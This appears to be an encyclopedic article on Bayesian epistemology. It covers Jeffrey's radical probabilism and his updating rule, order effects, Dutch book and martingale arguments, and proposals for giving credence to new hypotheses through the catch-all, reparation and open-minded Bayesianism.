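# Radical probabilism and the problem of new hypotheses for Bayesian agents

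## Jeffrey's case against updating only on certainties (1965 to 2006)

Bayesian epistemology is the branch of philosophy that treats belief as a matter of degree and applies the mathematics of probability to it. A Bayesian agent, which may be a person or a computer program, starts with a probability for each hypothesis it can formulate and changes those probabilities as evidence comes in. In the textbook version, the agent always does this by learning some fact for certain and then adjusting its other probabilities to fit.

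The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued for much of his career against the view that agents should update only on certainties, starting with his 1957 dissertation and the book *The Logic of Decision* (1965). His position, radical probabilism, is that rational belief change need not rest on anything learned for certain or follow one fixed rule. A separate difficulty, which John Earman pressed in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), is that an agent that has spread all its probability over the theories it knows has no obvious way to give any to a theory nobody has thought of yet. In 2020 Abram Demski drew on Jeffrey's ideas in an argument about agents whose hypotheses don't include the true one.

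### Credences, bets and conditioning

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. *Subjective Probability* (Jeffrey, 2004) explains credences through prices. A ticket might pay ten dollars if there was once life on Mars and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks one dollar is exactly the right price for it has a credence of 0.1 that Mars once had life. A person doesn't need an exact credence for every question, but the credences they do have should obey the laws of probability. For instance, certainties have a credence of 1, and if a claim can come true in several incompatible ways, the credence in it is the sum of the credences in those ways.

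The usual argument for these laws is the Dutch book, a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee the agent a loss. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it will not. That person will pay 60 cents each for two tickets, one that pays a dollar if it rains and one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the person loses 20 cents whatever the weather. An agent can refuse to bet, but Jeffrey took the loss to dramatize an inconsistency in how the agent values things, since the agent puts two different values on the same goods under two descriptions.

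Bayesians use conditional probability to update their credences over time. The probability of H given E, written p(H|E), is p(H and E) divided by p(E). Conditioning is the rule that an agent who learns E for certain, and nothing more, should replace its old credence in H with its old credence in H given E. For example, someone who learns that a fair die has landed on an even number should raise their credence in a six from 1/6 to 1/3. As the handbook entry *Conditionalization* explains, the rule gives every possibility incompatible with E a credence of zero and keeps the ratios among the rest. Once a proposition has credence 1, no later conditioning can lower it.

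### The voice on the record

Clarence Irving Lewis summed up the older view in the dictum "No probability without certainty". Jeffrey thought it a straitjacket, as Skyrms (2006) recounts in *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*. The objection begins with the question of which proposition the agent should condition on, since an experience may make many propositions certain at once and conditioning on different ones gives different answers. The natural reply is to condition on all of them together, but Jeffrey argued in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* that even the whole collection usually leaves too much out.

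Jeffrey took an example from *Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982). Someone is about to hear a record of a Shakespeare reading, and is sure that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, with a credence of about 0.5 in each. On hearing the voice, the listener raises the credence in Gielgud to about 0.9. Definite features of the sound cause and justify this shift, but the listener cannot describe them in a sentence, and would not recognize the (immensely long) sentence if somebody else wrote it out. Jeffrey thought the case typical of how people recognize faces, handwriting and familiar food.

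Jeffrey agreed that it would be good to have a sentence that expressed the evidence, so that the listener could condition on it. But few people could produce one, and failing to do so is not irrational. Even if some sentence must express any definite evidence, this shows at most that a different agent, with a far richer language, could have conditioned on it. The listener does not meet the general requirement stated in *Superconditioning* (2024), that the agent's own propositions include one that fully captures what the agent learned.

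When is conditioning right, then? Write p for the old credences and q for the new ones. Jeffrey's answer is that q comes from p by conditioning on E exactly when two conditions hold:

- the agent is now certain of E, so q(E) = 1;
- credences given E have not moved, so q(H|E) = p(H|E) for every H.

The proof is that if q(E) = 1, then q(H) = q(H|E), which equals p(H|E) by the condition on unmoved credences. Philosophers call this condition rigidity, and in the case of the record it fails for any sentence the listener could offer as E. For example, hearing the voice makes the listener certain that the record works, but it also raises their credence in Gielgud given a working record from 0.5 to 0.9.

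Jeffrey's move was to keep rigidity and drop the demand for certainty. Divide the possibilities into a partition, a set of alternatives of which exactly one is true. Here the alternatives are O (Olivier) and G (Gielgud). Let H be the hypothesis that the reader, whoever he is, loved the actress Vivien Leigh. The laws of probability alone give

q(H) = q(O) q(H|O) + q(G) q(H|G).

Nothing in the voice bears on whom either actor loved, so rigidity holds for both alternatives, and the old conditional credences can stand in for the new ones. In general, summing over the members E of the partition,

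q(H) = Σ q(E) p(H|E).

This is Jeffrey's rule. Suppose, for example, that the credence in H is 0.9 given Olivier and 0.1 given Gielgud. Before the record plays, H has credence 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Afterwards it has credence 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. If hearing the voice had raised the credence in Gielgud to 1, the rule would have given 0.1, the same as conditioning, which is the special case in which one alternative has credence 1.

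### When rigidity fails

Jeffrey did not offer his rule as universal, and wrote of it and conditioning that "neither is always right". Each follows from coherence alone when its conditions hold, and has no justification when they fail. An agent can make rigidity hold by choosing a partition so fine that each cell settles every question, but must then supply a new credence for every cell, which amounts to starting from scratch. Among the credences that satisfy rigidity and the new cell probabilities, Jeffrey's rule picks those closest to the old ones on several measures of distance. Jeffrey took this result as support for the measures rather than the rule.

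Rigidity can give the wrong result. Suppose a person initially treats "the hat is red" and "the light in here is red" as independent, then sees what looks like a red hat. Learning that the light is red should now make them less confident that the hat is red, because it would undercut what they saw. Yet updating by Jeffrey's rule on {the hat is red, the hat is not red} keeps the two propositions independent. *Holistic Conditionalization and Underminable Perceptual Learning* nonetheless defends Jeffrey's rule, and argues that the rival rule, holistic conditionalization, is a special case of it. One possible defence is that a partition into four cells, by the colour of the hat and the colour of the light, can produce the missing dependence. But the agent must then judge the four new credences directly, which leaves less for the formula to calculate.

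Sometimes new information bears directly on a conditional credence. Suppose that, after the record has played, a reliable biographer persuades the listener that the chance that Gielgud loved Leigh was 0.3, not 0.1, and gives no hint about who is reading. The credence that Gielgud is reading stays at 0.9, the credence in H given that he is reading rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and the credence in H rises from 0.18 to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. In *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, Bradley (2005) worked out a rule for such cases, called Adams conditioning. It is roughly the reverse of Jeffrey's rule, and Bradley also described changes of belief that fit neither rule.

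The most recent defence of non-rigid updating, Yablo's *Fine-Grained Evidence* (2026), starts from cases in which the agent learns something for certain. Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a fair coin, and a gambler has bet on three heads, which has a chance of 1/8. The gambler then learns that Al's coin or Betty's, or both, landed heads. The gambler's prior credence in this was 3/4, so conditioning raises the credence in three heads to 1/8 ÷ 3/4 = 1/6. Yablo accepts this figure if the news comes from a sign saying only that the two coins did not both land tails. But suppose the gambler instead sees the left-hand coin of the two land heads, cannot tell whether it is Al's or Betty's, and never sees the other. About Al's and Betty's coins, the gambler is again certain only that at least one landed heads. But the unseen coin has an even chance of heads, so the credence that both landed heads is 1/2,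 and the credence in three heads is 1/4.

Yablo's remedy, active conditioning, spreads credence over hypotheses about what the observer saw and averages the old credences given each. In the example, the gambler gives credence 1/2 to having seen Al's coin and 1/2 to having seen Betty's. His old credence in three heads is 1/4 given either hypothesis, so the average is also 1/4. This has the same form as Jeffrey's rule, applied to a partition of what the observer may have seen.

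An orthodox Bayesian will say that the gambler learned more than "Al's or Betty's", namely "the left-hand coin landed heads", and that conditioning on this sentence gives 1/4 without a new rule. That seems right for a single sighting, but it is less convincing in Yablo's variant, where the gambler glimpses a heads-up coin twice, with a curtain closing in between, and has to judge from the look of the coins and the length of the gap whether both glimpses were of the same one. A sentence that captured all of that would be bafflingly complex, and the gambler would need to have known beforehand how it bore on the bet. This is the Gielgud problem again. Yablo concedes that nothing is definitively wrong with the orthodox strategy.

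Yablo also reinterprets Jeffrey's best-known example, a cloth seen by candlelight. Credences in green, blue and violet start at 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 and end at 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The example is usually taken to show that Jeffrey's rule is for occasions when nothing becomes certain. But Jeffrey set up the example with "green, blue or violet" certain from the start. If other colours had been possible, looking at the cloth might well have made that disjunction certain. On Yablo's reading, conditioning fails because the look provides graded information about the alternatives as well as the certainty.

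None of these rules explains how observation produces the 0.70. Critics object to this omission and say it makes Jeffrey's rule less a norm for learning than a description of someone who stays coherent while changing their mind. Jeffrey answered that the agent can no more choose a different credence than choose to walk on air. That may be true of someone looking at a cloth, but it is less plausible for Yablo's gambler, who has to calculate that Al's coin landed heads with probability 3/4.

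### The order of updates

Under Jeffrey's rule, unlike conditioning, the order in which two pieces of evidence arrive can change the final credences. Let A be "it snowed overnight" and B "the trains are late", with credences of 30% in both, 20% in A alone, 20% in B alone and 30% in neither. A and B each start at 50%. Suppose uncertain evidence moves B to 60%. The rule scales up the credences in the two possibilities where B is true and scales down the other two, which raises A to 52%. Further evidence then moves A to 60%, which raises B to 61.5%. If the same two steps happen in the opposite order, A ends at 61.5% and B at 60%.

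| Credence (%, rounded) | Start | B to 60, then A to 60 | A to 60, then B to 60 | Ratio 3:2 for each, either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 | 41.5 | 41.5 | 42.9 |
| A only | 20 | 18.5 | 20 | 19.0 |
| B only | 20 | 20 | 18.5 | 19.0 |
| Neither | 30 | 20 | 20 | 19.0 |
| Total for A | 50 | 60 | 61.5 | 61.9 |
| Total for B | 50 | 61.5 | 60 | 61.9 |

Diaconis and Zabell proved that the order of two updates makes no difference exactly when updating on either partition leaves the probabilities of the other unchanged. In the example, updating on B changed the probability of A from 50% to 52%, so the order matters.

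In *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability*, Wagner traces the worry that this is a fault in the rule to two assumptions. The first is that the same new learning should lead to the same result in either order, which Wagner accepts. The second is that the same new learning means the same final probability, which Wagner calls "profoundly mistaken". Rudolf Carnap had already made this point in letters to Jeffrey in the late 1950s. The figure of 60% reflects old evidence as well as new. Evidence that takes A from 50% to 60% multiplies its odds by 1.5, while evidence that takes A from 52% to 60% multiplies them by only about 1.38, so the two sequences in the table contain different evidence.

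In 1978 Hartry Field removed the dependence on order by describing evidence by how it changes the odds. An uncertain update whose input is a likelihood ratio instead of a final probability is called virtual evidence. For a ratio of 3:2 in favour of B, the agent multiplies the two B cells by 3 and the other two by 2, then rescales so that everything adds up to 100%. The agent does the same for A. Because multiplication gives the same result in any order, both routes end with A and B at 61.9%. Wagner showed that equal odds ratios are always sufficient for the results to agree and, under mild conditions, necessary. Jeffrey had once tried a simpler repair that used ratios of new to old probabilities instead of odds, but in his own worked example it produced an intermediate set of "probabilities" that added up to 441/437. He later found the correction but never published it.

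So the objection does not show that the updates are incoherent, but using ratios creates another difficulty. Field had tied each ratio to a sensory stimulus, and Daniel Garber pointed out in 1980 that repeated exposure to one stimulus would then drive the credence towards 1. Ten identical glances at 3:2 each would raise a credence of 50% to 98%. Untying the ratio from the stimulus avoids this, because a glance that provides nothing new can then have a ratio of 1:1. David Christensen and Jonathan Weisberg raised a related problem, which *Conditionalization* summarizes: if the experience alone fixes the ratio, background beliefs cannot affect how strong the evidence is, as they should. For example, an object's greenish look is weaker evidence that it is green for someone who suspects that the light bulb is green. So although two updates with fixed ratios always commute, the same two experiences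 may supply different ratios when their order changes.

### What still constrains belief

If no single rule governs every change, it may look as if a radical probabilist can believe anything tomorrow. There is a well-known argument that only conditioning is safe. David Lewis devised it and Paul Teller published it in 1973. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.8 in A given E, but plans to drop to 0.6 in A if E turns out true. A bookie who knows the plan sells the agent three tickets, each at a price the agent thinks fair:

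- 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if A and E are both true;
- 40 cents for a ticket that pays 80 cents if E is false;
- 10 cents for a ticket that pays 20 cents if E is true.

The agent has paid 90 cents. If E is false, the agent gets 80 cents back. If E is true, the agent collects 20 cents, and the bookie buys back the $1 ticket, which is now a plain bet on A, at the agent's new price of 60 cents. The agent again receives 80 cents in total, and so loses 10 cents either way.

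The bookie had to know in advance that the agent's credence would fall short of 0.8, and by how much. An agent that was going to overshoot would profit from the same tickets. Bas van Fraassen observed that no strategy guarantees a win against someone who has no rule fixed beforehand, hears E, thinks it over and settles on 0.6. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets this out in detail. The argument therefore counts only against a settled policy of departing from conditioning. Brad Armendt's parallel 1980 argument for Jeffrey's rule has the same limit. Radical probabilists can accept both arguments, since they deny that an agent needs a settled policy.

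Even an agent with no policy for updating must satisfy one constraint. Michael Goldstein (1983) and van Fraassen (1984) showed that a present credence must equal the present expectation of the future credence, which is the martingale condition. Skyrms derives it from two tickets. One pays $1 if tomorrow's credence in A is 0.9 and A is true. The other pays $1 if tomorrow's credence in A is 0.9, whether or not A is true. Tomorrow either both tickets will be worthless, or the first will be worth 90 cents and the second $1. Today's prices must therefore stand in the ratio 0.9 to 1, or someone can profit by trading one ticket against the other. So today's credence in A, given that tomorrow's will be 0.9, must be 0.9. The same holds for every other value, and averaging over them gives the condition. The derivation does not specify how the agent gets from today's credence to tomorrow's.

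So a listener with a credence of 0.5 in Gielgud can consistently expect to end at 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability, but can't expect a 70% chance of ending at 0.9 and a 30% chance of ending at 0.1. The expected credence would then be 0.66, and the listener's credence should already be 0.66. Jeffrey's rule alone would not rule out the inconsistent expectation, because each of those future states could satisfy rigidity.

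The martingale condition gives the wrong answer when an agent expects to forget something. William Talbott's example is a person who had spaghetti last night and is 99% sure of it. In a year she will have forgotten, and since she eats spaghetti one night in ten, her credence will be about 0.1. She obviously should not move towards 0.1 now. David Christensen gave the example of someone who has just taken a drug that will make him believe he can fly. The condition therefore applies only when the agent regards the coming change as learning, and the betting argument does not distinguish learning from forgetting or the effects of a drug. Christensen concluded that bets placed at different times reveal no real inconsistency, which would also defeat the betting argument for conditioning.

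Where it applies, the martingale condition is surprisingly strong. Earman had charged that the Bayesian convergence theorems, which are about credences settling down as evidence accumulates, need strict conditioning. Skyrms's *Convergence in Radical Probabilism* (1994) answered that they do not, and the 2006 paper states the result in a few lines. If an agent's credence in A satisfies the martingale condition on each day of an endless succession of days, a standard theorem of probability theory applies to the sequence of credences.

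The reason again involves betting. Suppose a trader buys a $1 ticket on A from the agent whenever the agent's credence drops below 0.4, sells it back once the credence passes 0.6, and repeats. Each completed round earns at least 20 cents. The trader can lose money only on the last, unfinished round, and at most 40 cents. But the agent considers every trade fair, so it must expect the trader to make zero profit on average. It must therefore expect no more than two completed rounds on average, and give probability zero to infinitely many. The same holds for any other pair of levels, so the agent must give probability zero to its credence swinging endlessly. As an idealization, Skyrms assumes that the truth about everything eventually comes out and all bets are settled. The standard theorem also requires the laws of probability to hold for infinite sums, although Sandy Zabell (2002) proved a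 version without that requirement.

Under the theorem, the agent is certain that its credence in A will settle on some value, which need not be 0 or 1. A credence that stays at 0.5 forever satisfies the martingale condition, and so does one that settles close to 1 when A is false. Two agents can each be certain that their credences will settle, yet settle on different values. An agent can also be wrong that its credence will settle, since the credence may swing forever if the world follows a course to which the agent gave probability zero.

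## The catch-all hypothesis and the problem of new theories (1970 to 2001)

Conditioning can never revive a hypothesis that has probability zero. By Bayes' theorem, the credence in H after learning E is

p(H|E) = p(E|H) p(H) / p(E).

If p(H) is zero, p(H | E) is also zero, however well H predicted E. Jeffrey's rule doesn't help, because it averages conditional credences in H that are all zero as well. A theory that nobody has formulated poses a worse problem, because a probability function assigns numbers to a fixed collection of propositions, and a theory outside that collection has no probability for the evidence to raise.

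In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) illustrate this with a food inspector who orders five dishes and tests each for salmonella with a paper strip. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five strips are positive. If she started with a credence of 0.5 in each hypothesis, conditioning makes her more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless, even though a careless kitchen had only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of producing this result. Then it occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. If she had given this hypothesis a credence of just 0.001 beforehand, she would now be 86% sure of it. But she had not thought of it, and she cannot add it by conditioning.

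In a discussion published in 1962 and reproduced in *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), the statistician G. A. Barnard told Leonard Savage that nobody can ever list every hypothesis at the start. In 1980, Clark Glymour anticipated the reply that an ideal agent could have done so. According to Aronowitz's *The Problem of New Theories*, Glymour thought this reply gave up on explaining how scientists argue, even at their best.

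### A reserve for theories nobody has thought of

In 1970 Abner Shimony suggested adding a catch-all hypothesis to the list, the hypothesis that none of the others is true. Salmon, in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (1990), describes it as part of Shimony's "tempered personalism", which lets the history of science constrain personal probabilities. Hypotheses proposed by serious scientists sometimes succeed, so each should have a credence above zero. But scientists have often had to choose among theories before anyone had conceived of the successful one, so the named theories should have fairly low credences and the catch-all a fairly high one.

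Wenmackers and Romeijn report that Shimony also advised against giving the catch-all a number. This advice is hard to follow literally, because if two named theories have credences of 0.3 and 0.2, the laws of probability give the catch-all 0.5. An agent that wants to leave the catch-all's credence open can specify only the ratio of the other two credences, 3 to 2, not their total.

There is a bigger difficulty once evidence arrives. With two named theories, T1 and T2, and the catch-all C, the denominator of Bayes' theorem is

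p(E) = p(T1) p(E|T1) + p(T2) p(E|T2) + p(C) p(E|C).

Unlike T1 and T2, C makes no predictions, so p(E|C) has no definite value. C covers every theory that anyone might one day propose. Some of these would guarantee E and others would rule it out, and Salmon thought that weighing them up would mean guessing the future history of science. The new credence in T1 depends heavily on p(E|C). If the credences in T1, T2 and C are still 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and E has a probability of 0.9 given T1 and 0.1 given T2, then learning E raises the credence in T1 to 0.93 if p(E|C) is 0, but only to 0.34 if p(E|C) is 1.

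One could set the missing p(E|C) to the weighted average of the named theories' likelihoods, here 0.58. Strevens (2012), in *Notes on Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, asks why anyone would bother to formulate new theories if they would predict much the same as the old ones. Using the average also prevents evidence from changing the credence in C, so five positive strips in a row would not make the inspector more suspicious that she had missed something.

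Salmon's own solution was to stop asking for the probability of a single theory and compare theories in pairs. Dividing Bayes' theorem for T1 by Bayes' theorem for T2 cancels p(E), and with it the catch-all:

p(T1|E) / p(T2|E) = [p(T1) / p(T2)] × [p(E|T1) / p(E|T2)].

In the example, the odds on T1 against T2 go from 3:2 to 27:2, whatever C might predict. Salmon agreed with Thomas Kuhn, the historian of scientific revolutions, that scientists always choose between rivals and don't abandon a theory until they have a replacement. If so, ratios are enough for choosing between theories.

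These ratios are not enough for every purpose, as one of Salmon's own examples shows. In 1831 the physicist David Brewster objected that the wave theory of light could not explain the dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that has passed through certain gases. The particle theory, which Brewster preferred, could not explain them either. Salmon remarks that, in hindsight, the catch-all looked very strong at this point, since the lines had to do with the structure of atoms and helped to overthrow classical physics. But the ratio between the wave theory and the particle theory does not reflect this. A physicist deciding whether to look for a third theory needs to know how likely it is that both existing ones are wrong, and Salmon conceded that the ratios provide only comparisons.

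### Earman's objections and Maher's reply

On the account that Earman examined in *Bayes or Bust?*, scientists shave a new theory's first credence off the catch-all, which serves as "a well for initial probabilities for as yet unborn theories". If the catch-all C has 0.5 and a new theory gets 0.1, C drops to 0.4, while the existing theories T1 and T2 keep their 0.3 and 0.2. Earman was not satisfied with this account, and Wenmackers and Romeijn record two objections.

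The first problem is that later theories get smaller and smaller shares. If each new theory takes half of what is left in a reserve of 0.5, the first gets 0.25 and the tenth less than 0.0005. Other schedules only delay the problem, because the reserve can give at most fifty theories 0.01 each. Yet a theory is not less plausible because it came late. Evidence can replenish the reserve. If E refutes T1, for instance, the 0.3 that T1 held passes to the surviving hypotheses, including C. But how much of it C receives depends on p(E|C), which nobody can specify. Strevens adds that an agent who was too optimistic about having covered the possibilities may run out of reserve.

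An agent could reserve no credence for new theories and instead lower its credences in the existing ones whenever a new one appears. But if those credences add up to 1 beforehand, the agent is committed to betting, at very unfavourable odds, that no plausible new theory will turn up. Strevens doubts that any scientist would take that bet.

Earman's other objection is that shaving doesn't account for scientific revolutions. It leaves the credences in the old theories unchanged, but a radically new theory can change those too. Someone who discovers that gravity could work in a way they had never considered may well lose confidence in the theories of gravity they already knew. A Bayesian could respond by claiming to describe only what Kuhn called normal science, in which scientists work within a shared framework. Earman replied that if every redistribution from the catch-all counts as a revolution,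 then revolutions happen "with monotonous frequency" and Bayesianism applies to almost nothing. On Aronowitz's reading, this objection belongs with Earman's charge that Bayesians can guarantee convergence on the truth only by crediting the agent with a great deal of knowledge that it did not acquire by rational means.

Maher (1995), in *Probabilities for new theories*, reached the opposite conclusion, that Bayesian theory deals successfully with theories nobody has entertained before, because it can specify what sorts of method an agent should use to assign them probabilities. It also allows the probabilities of existing theories to change as a result, so it at least does not forbid Earman's revolutions.

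The claim about methods is plausible when a method relies on features that an agent can describe in advance. Salmon noted, for example, that theories from serious scientists have a reasonable record of success, that theories from cranks have almost none, and that theories from scientists working outside their specialty deserve some caution. Before the next theory arrives, an agent could ask whether it would be better to give a physicist's proposal a tenth of the reserve or half of it. But one physicist may propose two theories that differ greatly in merit because of details that nobody could have described beforehand. Permission to revise the old credences also gives an agent no guidance on how to revise them. Aronowitz suspects that there is a deeper problem, because how much credence a theory deserves should depend partly on how its author arrived at it, and Bayesians do not usually treat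 the invention of theories as part of rationality.

### Mercury and the problem of old evidence

Once a new theory has somehow received a credence, it should get credit for the facts it explains, including those already known. Glymour argued in 1980 that conditioning gives it no credit for the known ones. The usual example is Mercury. Astronomers discovered in the nineteenth century that the planet's perihelion, its closest point to the Sun, shifts in a way that Newtonian physics could not fully explain. Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, implies the observed shift, and physicists have always counted this among the strongest evidence for the theory. But they were certain of the shift (E) long before the theory (H) existed, so p(E) and p(E|H) both equal 1. Bayes' theorem then gives p(H|E) = p(H), which means that conditioning on the shift does not raise the theory's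 credence.

Colin Howson and Peter Urbach proposed that the agent condition on E using the credence they would have had in E if they had not known it. Strevens objects that this breaks the rule of conditioning, which uses the agent's present credences. It is also hard to say what credence a person would have had in a fact that astronomers established before that person was born.

Daniel Garber answered in 1983 that physicists did learn something new in 1915: that H implies E. They could condition on this instead of on E. But the laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, so a perfectly coherent agent would already have known that H implies E. Garber therefore treated "H implies E" as a separate proposition, so that an agent could have a credence below 1 in it. He required only that the agent give zero credence to the possibility that H and this proposition are both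 true while E is false.

Van Fraassen objected that this condition is too weak to make the new proposition mean implication. Jeffrey, following Garber, acknowledged that other readings of the proposition also satisfy the condition. Yet an agent that respected every law of implication would presumably be certain of all such links from the start, so it would have none left to learn in 1915.

Garber also pointed out that learning that H implies E raises the agent's credence in H exactly when the agent had thought H more likely to imply E if H was true than if it was false. Jeffrey illustrated this condition in *Bayesianism with a Human Face*. Newton could expect a true theory of gravity to explain the tides, so discovering that his theory explained them supported it. By contrast, a theory of acupuncture that implied the correct value of the gravitational red shift would lose credibility, because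 a theory that implies something so remote from its subject probably contradicts itself and so implies everything.

This condition doesn't depend on whether E is true, but David Lewis suggested a way to include that. Let T be the proposition that H implies the true account of the tides, and suppose Newton was sure H implied some account of them but didn't know whether it was the true one. If H is true, it can't imply anything false, so p(T|H) = 1 and p(H|T) = p(H)/p(T). If his credence is 0.2 in H and 0.4 in T, learning T raises his credence in H to 0.5. John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore extended the result to a theorist who is surprised to find that H implies anything about the tides, as long as the surprise would not itself make the theorist doubt H.

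None of this helps when a scientist builds a theory to fit a known fact, because the scientist then knows the link between them from the start. Strevens mentions Darwin, who meant his theory to account for the origin of species, and Einstein, who designed special relativity to treat moving magnets and moving coils symmetrically. Both theories surely deserve credit for succeeding. Strevens also notes that the existing proofs show that learning the link raises the credence in H, but not that the increase is large when the rival theories imply little about E.

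### Jeffrey's reparation and Wagner's extension

Jeffrey returned to the problem in 1991 with a new rule, which he called reparation and developed in *Probability reparation* (Jeffrey, 1995). The agent goes back to her credences from before she knew either E or the link, and works out how both discoveries together should have changed them.

In the table's example, the agent starts with a credence of 20% in H and 10% in E, and sees no connection between them. Learning E leaves its credence in H at 20%, as the second column shows.

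| Credence (%, rounded) | Start | After E only | After the link only | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H and E | 2 | 20 | 20 | 71 |
| H without E | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E without H | 8 | 80 | 8 | 29 |
| Neither | 72 | 0 | 72 | 0 |
| Total for H | 20 | 20 | 20 | 71 |

Suppose the agent starts again from the original probabilities and discovers that H implies E before learning E. "H without E" is now impossible, so its 18% must go somewhere. If the agent struck it out and rescaled the rest, H would fall from 20% to 2.4% merely because somebody had worked out one of its consequences, and conditioning on E would only bring H back to 20%. Reparation makes up for this loss by moving the 18% to "H and E". H then stays at 20% but predicts E with certainty, so conditioning on E raises it to 20/28, or 71%. An agent who learned E first should end up at the same figure, so for that agent discovering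 the link moves H from 20% to 71%.

Carl Wagner extended the method to cases in which the old evidence is uncertain and the theory only makes it probable. *Old Evidence and New Explanation III* (Wagner 2001) relies on the principle, from his work on the order of updates, that the same learning should change the odds by the same factor. For example, suppose an agent with the same starting credences makes a blurred observation that multiplies the odds on E by 81, which raises E from 10% to 90% and leaves H at 20%. The agent then discovers that H gives E a probability of 50%, where it had assumed 10%.

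To combine the two, the agent returns to the starting credences and revises the H rows, so that "H and E" and "H without E" have 10% each. The rows without H stay at 8% and 72%. The agent then multiplies the two rows that contain E by 81, which gives 810, 10, 648 and 72, and rescales all four to add up to 100%. H ends at 53%. The credence in E also rises, from 90% to 95%, because a theory that makes the observation less surprising makes it easier to believe. Wagner also considered a hypothesis that bears on a countable family of evidence propositions, and argued that no approach of Garber's type can reproduce the results.

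In the Mercury case, though, nobody had a credence in general relativity before astronomers knew about the shift, so the agent has to reconstruct one for the starting column, much as Howson and Urbach's method requires. Climenhaga would avoid the reconstruction by reading such probabilities as degrees to which one proposition supports another, whatever anyone believes. But the starting column gives H 20%, so someone must already have formulated the theory and assigned it a number. A physicist in 1915 could use reparation to work out how much Mercury's shift should raise the credence in general relativity, but not how much credence to take from the catch-all in the first place.

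## Rules for adding a hypothesis that nobody had thought of (2013 to 2026)

The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a rule for what should happen to an agent's existing credences when it becomes aware of a new possibility. In an example from Chambers and Hayashi, a student is choosing between two doctoral programmes, each of which might lead to a job at a research university or at a teaching college. That makes four possible states of the world. If the student then realizes that graduates also go into the private sector, there are nine. Under the rule, the student's old credences in the four states should equal the new credences conditional on one of those four being the true one. With p for the old credences, p⁺ for the new ones and O for the old space of possibilities,

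p⁺(H|O) = p(H).

This is a rigidity condition, like the one behind Jeffrey's rule. It also explains the name, because an agent that followed the rule and later learned that the new possibilities were false would get its old credences back by conditioning.

Under the rule, if the new hypothesis is incompatible with all the old ones, the ratios between the old hypotheses' credences stay the same. Suppose T1 and T2 have credences of 0.6 and 0.4. Giving the new hypothesis 0.1 lowers them to 0.54 and 0.36, and giving it 0.5 lowers them to 0.3 and 0.2. The ratio is 3:2 in both cases, so the rule doesn't determine how much credence the new hypothesis should get.

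Karni and Vierø derived the rule from axioms about choice. One is that an agent's ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which actions it is considering. They also required the agent's preferences, conditional on the old space, to stay the same after the discovery. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later generalized the result to discoveries that rule out some of the old possibilities.

### Splitting the catch-all

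Wenmackers and Romeijn built a similar rule into a framework they call open-minded Bayesianism, which also lets old evidence count in favour of a new hypothesis. They treat a hypothesis as a set of probability functions, each of which assigns a probability to every possible sequence of evidence. In their example of a food inspector, "the kitchen takes precautions" is the function that gives each dish an independent 1% chance of testing positive, and "the kitchen is careless" is the function that raises this chance to 20%. The catch-all is the set of all other probability functions on the same evidence. It includes functions on which infection spreads from dish to dish, and the function on which every test is positive, which the inspector has not yet singled out.

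This makes the catch-all precise without requiring anyone to list its contents. But it represents a theory only by what the theory predicts about the evidence. Wenmackers and Romeijn acknowledge that, strictly speaking, they deal with new hypotheses rather than new theories.

The agent in this framework conditions on new evidence as usual. When it thinks of a new hypothesis, it splits the catch-all into that hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, and keeps the ratios between the old hypotheses' probabilities the same. The framework has a "vocal" and a "silent" version, which differ in how the agent treats the catch-all.

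A vocal agent gives the catch-all a prior, τ, and a likelihood, x, but leaves both as unknowns. If the inspector divides the remaining probability equally between her two hypotheses about the kitchen, each starts at (1 − τ)/2. Her credences after the tests depend on τ and x, so she can't calculate numerical values for them. But the unknowns cancel in the ratio of the two credences, so she can still say that carelessness is now 3.2 million times as probable as precautions.

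A silent agent never mentions the catch-all, and states every credence on the supposition that one of the named hypotheses is true. When the inspector thinks of contaminated strips, she widens the supposition to include them, gives contamination a credence directly, and scales down her credences in the other two hypotheses. She does not have to consult the five test results when she picks the new credence, so it is unclear whether the old evidence has supported the new hypothesis.

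Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore recommend a hybrid. The agent stays silent until a new hypothesis turns up, then becomes vocal just long enough to decide what prior the hypothesis should have had before the evidence came in. It then conditions on the old evidence again. Suppose the inspector decides that contamination should have had a prior of 1%, and splits the other 99% equally between the two original hypotheses. The probability of five positive tests is 0.01⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ if the kitchen takes precautions, 0.2⁵ = 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ if it is careless and 1 if the strips are contaminated. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives about 5 × 10⁻¹¹, 0.00016 and 0.01, so the posterior probability of contamination is 98.4%.

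| | Precautions | Careless | Contaminated strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of five positives | 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 |
| Credence after the tests, two hypotheses | 0.00003% | 99.99997% | none |
| Prior assigned afterwards | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% |
| Credence after the tests, three hypotheses | under 0.000001% | 1.6% | 98.4% |

The answer depends on the 1% prior. A prior of one in a million would have given 0.6%, while equal priors for all three hypotheses, which Wenmackers and Romeijn use in their own calculation, give 99.97%. Their framework doesn't supply the prior. They say base rates or other objective information can help to set it, and otherwise they leave it to what Earman called "arational" considerations. An inspector can look up how often test strips are bad, but a physicist in 1915 had no comparable record for theories like general relativity.

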